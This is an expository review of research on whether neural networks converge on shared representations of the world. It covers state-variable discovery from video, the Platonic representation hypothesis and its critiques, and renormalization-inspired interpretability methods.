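In an older experiment, *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) used video without specifying which quantities to measure. They trained a network to compress each frame into a short list of numbers and predict the next frame from that list. They estimated the system's number of independent variables from the spacing of these lists, then trained a second network to compress each list to that many numbers.

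A rigid double pendulum has four state variables, the angle and angular velocity of each arm. The network's estimate was 4.7, according to the announcement of the published version (Columbia Engineering, 2022). The method also found 8 variables for a lava lamp, 8 for an inflatable dancing figure and 24 for a fire, but nobody knows the correct numbers for those. Two of the variables the network found for the pendulum corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. The researchers couldn't match the other two to any velocity, energy or combination they tried.

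Each time the researchers restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but different ones. Columbia Engineering took this as a sign that there are alternative ways to describe the universe, which is too strong a conclusion for the pendulum. If two sets of four variables each determine the pendulum's state completely and contain no other information, then each set determines the other, and they differ only in how they label the same states. Training another network to translate between the variables from different runs would test whether this is the case.

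In his commentary *Learning state variables for physical systems*, the engineer Boris Kramer also warns that the variables have no units and may not be physical quantities like pressure or velocity, so an expert still has to work out what they mean. A later method, in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), requires the variables to change smoothly as the system moves. This rules out many awkward relabellings but still allows smooth ones.

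Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) compared repeated runs on a larger scale in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*. Each network received the position and velocity of a system such as a pendulum or a planet and had to predict the acceleration. The network learned a single function of position and velocity, then added up 172 terms built from the function's slopes and curvatures. Even for a weight on a spring, where one term would do, the first network they examined used 42.

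Networks trained from 50 random starting points per system gave very different weights to the terms. Fu and colleagues then reduced each network's terms to the single combination that varied most, and these combinations were strongly correlated between networks. Some of this agreement follows from the design, because the terms have to add up to the acceleration, so networks that predict it correctly will tend to have similar main combinations.

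Physicists can derive the same motion from the Hamiltonian, which for simple systems is kinetic plus potential energy, or from the Lagrangian, which is kinetic minus potential. More than 90 per cent of the networks learned something like the Hamiltonian when trained only on a spring or a pendulum, but most moved towards the Lagrangian as training included harder systems. For a double pendulum, the Lagrangian accounted for the network's terms with an $R^2$ of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the Hamiltonian.

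Fu and colleagues suggest that the networks settled on the Lagrangian because it works directly with the coordinates they were given, whereas the Hamiltonian needs a special form of momentum. Training on harder systems first made different terms prominent. Since every network received position and velocity from the beginning, the experiment tests whether learners agree on a law, not whether they would find the variables by themselves.

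### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Large commercial models differ more from one another than repeated runs of one small network do. In 2024, Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality (the Platonic representation hypothesis). Their comparisons suggested that models' internal representations become more alike as the models become more capable, according to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026).

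Their main measure compares which items two models represent as similar. Suppose a vision model receives 1,000 photographs and a language model receives their captions. For each photograph, the measure finds the ten other photographs that the vision model represents most similarly, then the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly to that photograph's caption. The score is the fraction of those ten photographs whose captions are also on the second list, so three matches give 0.3. Two unrelated models would average about 0.01.

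Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks deeper or wider can raise similarity scores even without real convergence. For example, when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and keep the best score, deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling which inputs are paired and recalculating the score many times to estimate how much similarity to expect by chance.

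This correction removed most of the convergence in measures of overall geometry. The representations in vision and language models still matched significantly in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared neighbourhoods.

Later work supports the weaker version and shows some of its limits. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) covers 204 pairs of models. The researchers counted a shared neighbour only if both models gave it nearly the same similarity score, and they gradually tightened this requirement. As they did, agreement fell substantially, and so did the tendency for more capable models to agree more.

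Measured agreement between models also depends on the size of the test set. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes a finding by Koepke and colleagues that agreement between vision and language models falls sharply when researchers use more inputs but keep the neighbour lists the same length. Agreement stays stable if the lists grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Ten neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of 1,000 inputs but only the closest 0.01 per cent of 100,000, so models must make much finer distinctions to agree on the larger set. The models seem to share a coarse grouping of the world and to differ in the detail within each group.

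These studies only partly meet the requirements for a fair experiment. Nobody has an independent list of the forced variables behind photographs and captions. Rotating or uniformly stretching a model's internal space doesn't change the neighbour measure, but some other relabellings do. A reader commenting on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of colours, which can form a tight cluster when recorded as red, green and blue components but not as hue, saturation and lightness. For instance, two nearly black colours with different tints are close in the first system and can be far apart in the second. A low score can therefore mean that two models hold the same information in different forms.

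### Shared data and training pressures

Even perfect agreement between large models wouldn't show that physics caused it. The models learn from overlapping collections of text and images, which people wrote, photographed and captioned. *An Ontology of Representations* objects that models are converging on "the human-scale world as filtered through human instruments and theories". A photograph and its caption are different kinds of data, but a person chose what to photograph and what to mention.

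*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* traces shared concepts to similar senses, scales and pressures, and counts human writing as another layer of shared environment. It also stresses the pressure to compress data. For example, describing an apple as one object with a position and a velocity takes much less information than describing it atom by atom. Agreement between two language models could come from any of these sources as well as from physics.

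The post also describes work by Fort and colleagues on image classifiers. An ordinary classifier and a person agree on nearly all natural photographs of apples, but changing a few pixels so slightly that the person barely notices can make the classifier label an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on copies of each image at several resolutions and required consistent answers. Fooling these classifiers took changes that people could understand. For example, the changes that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and made the cloud's white areas into snow.

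The training images were of the same general kind in both cases, so the closer match with human vision came from the design of the learner. The ordinary classifier's categories matched human ones on typical images but differed on unusual ones. A definition of "forced" that covers only typical states would count the two sets of categories as the same. This is reasonable for predicting a gas but risky for someone looking for exceptions.

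One reader objected that physical and evolutionary explanations overlap, since wings evolved repeatedly because the laws of physics limit how anything can fly. The objection is fair, and it means the two hypotheses make the same prediction whenever learners share both a world and a training method. Their predictions differ when the learners' circumstances differ. If physics is the main cause, networks trained on data about the same gas from different sensors, with different designs and forecasting tasks, should still represent the same conserved quantities whenever their tasks require them. Agreement between the networks should weaken as their circumstances diverge if shared circumstances are the main cause. None of the experiments above varied the architecture, the data and the goal together on a system with known forced variables.

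### Renormalization as a tool for reading networks

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose applying the methods of renormalization to the networks themselves. They want to find the scales at which a network organises information, work out which features matter at each scale, and establish when one can safely ignore the rest. Existing tools already show hints of such a hierarchy. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into separate features, may find a single feature for "scientist" that a larger autoencoder may split into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

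A magnet has an obvious scale, the distance between spins, but a network has many candidates. Two words might count as close because they are neighbours in a sentence, have similar meanings, or produce similar activity in the network. Greenspan and colleagues don't expect a single correct blocking rule, but they think several might lead to the same large-scale description. They would have to show this, because otherwise the features found could reflect the investigator's choice of rule more than the network.

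They would also have to show that discarding the supposedly irrelevant features barely changes the network's behaviour. Checking this only on ordinary inputs would not give the worst-case guarantees they want. In an image classifier, for example, tiny pixel details seem irrelevant on nearly every photograph, but someone who chooses those details carefully can control the classifier's answer.

A post on the blog Fruit of Preterition turns the proposal into a specific procedure:

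1. For each pair of inputs, calculate how much a small training step on one would change the network's output on the other.
2. Build a random walk that moves most often between strongly linked inputs.
3. Find the eigenvalues of the walk and look for a gap.
4. Use PCCA+, the method for merging a molecule's shapes into macrostates, to merge the inputs into as many groups as the gap indicates.

Without a gap, the investigator has no grounds for trusting a short description. The same procedure can group the network's parameters instead of its inputs. The post suggests that the parameters may look tangled because one parameter has different roles for different inputs, and averaging over all inputs mixes those roles together. If so, analysing one kind of input at a time should produce clearer gaps; if it doesn't, the parameters really are tangled.

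The procedure still has no clear equivalent of fixed points or universality. Without them, a gap can suggest how many groups to use for one network, but it gives no reason to expect the same groups in a network with a different design.
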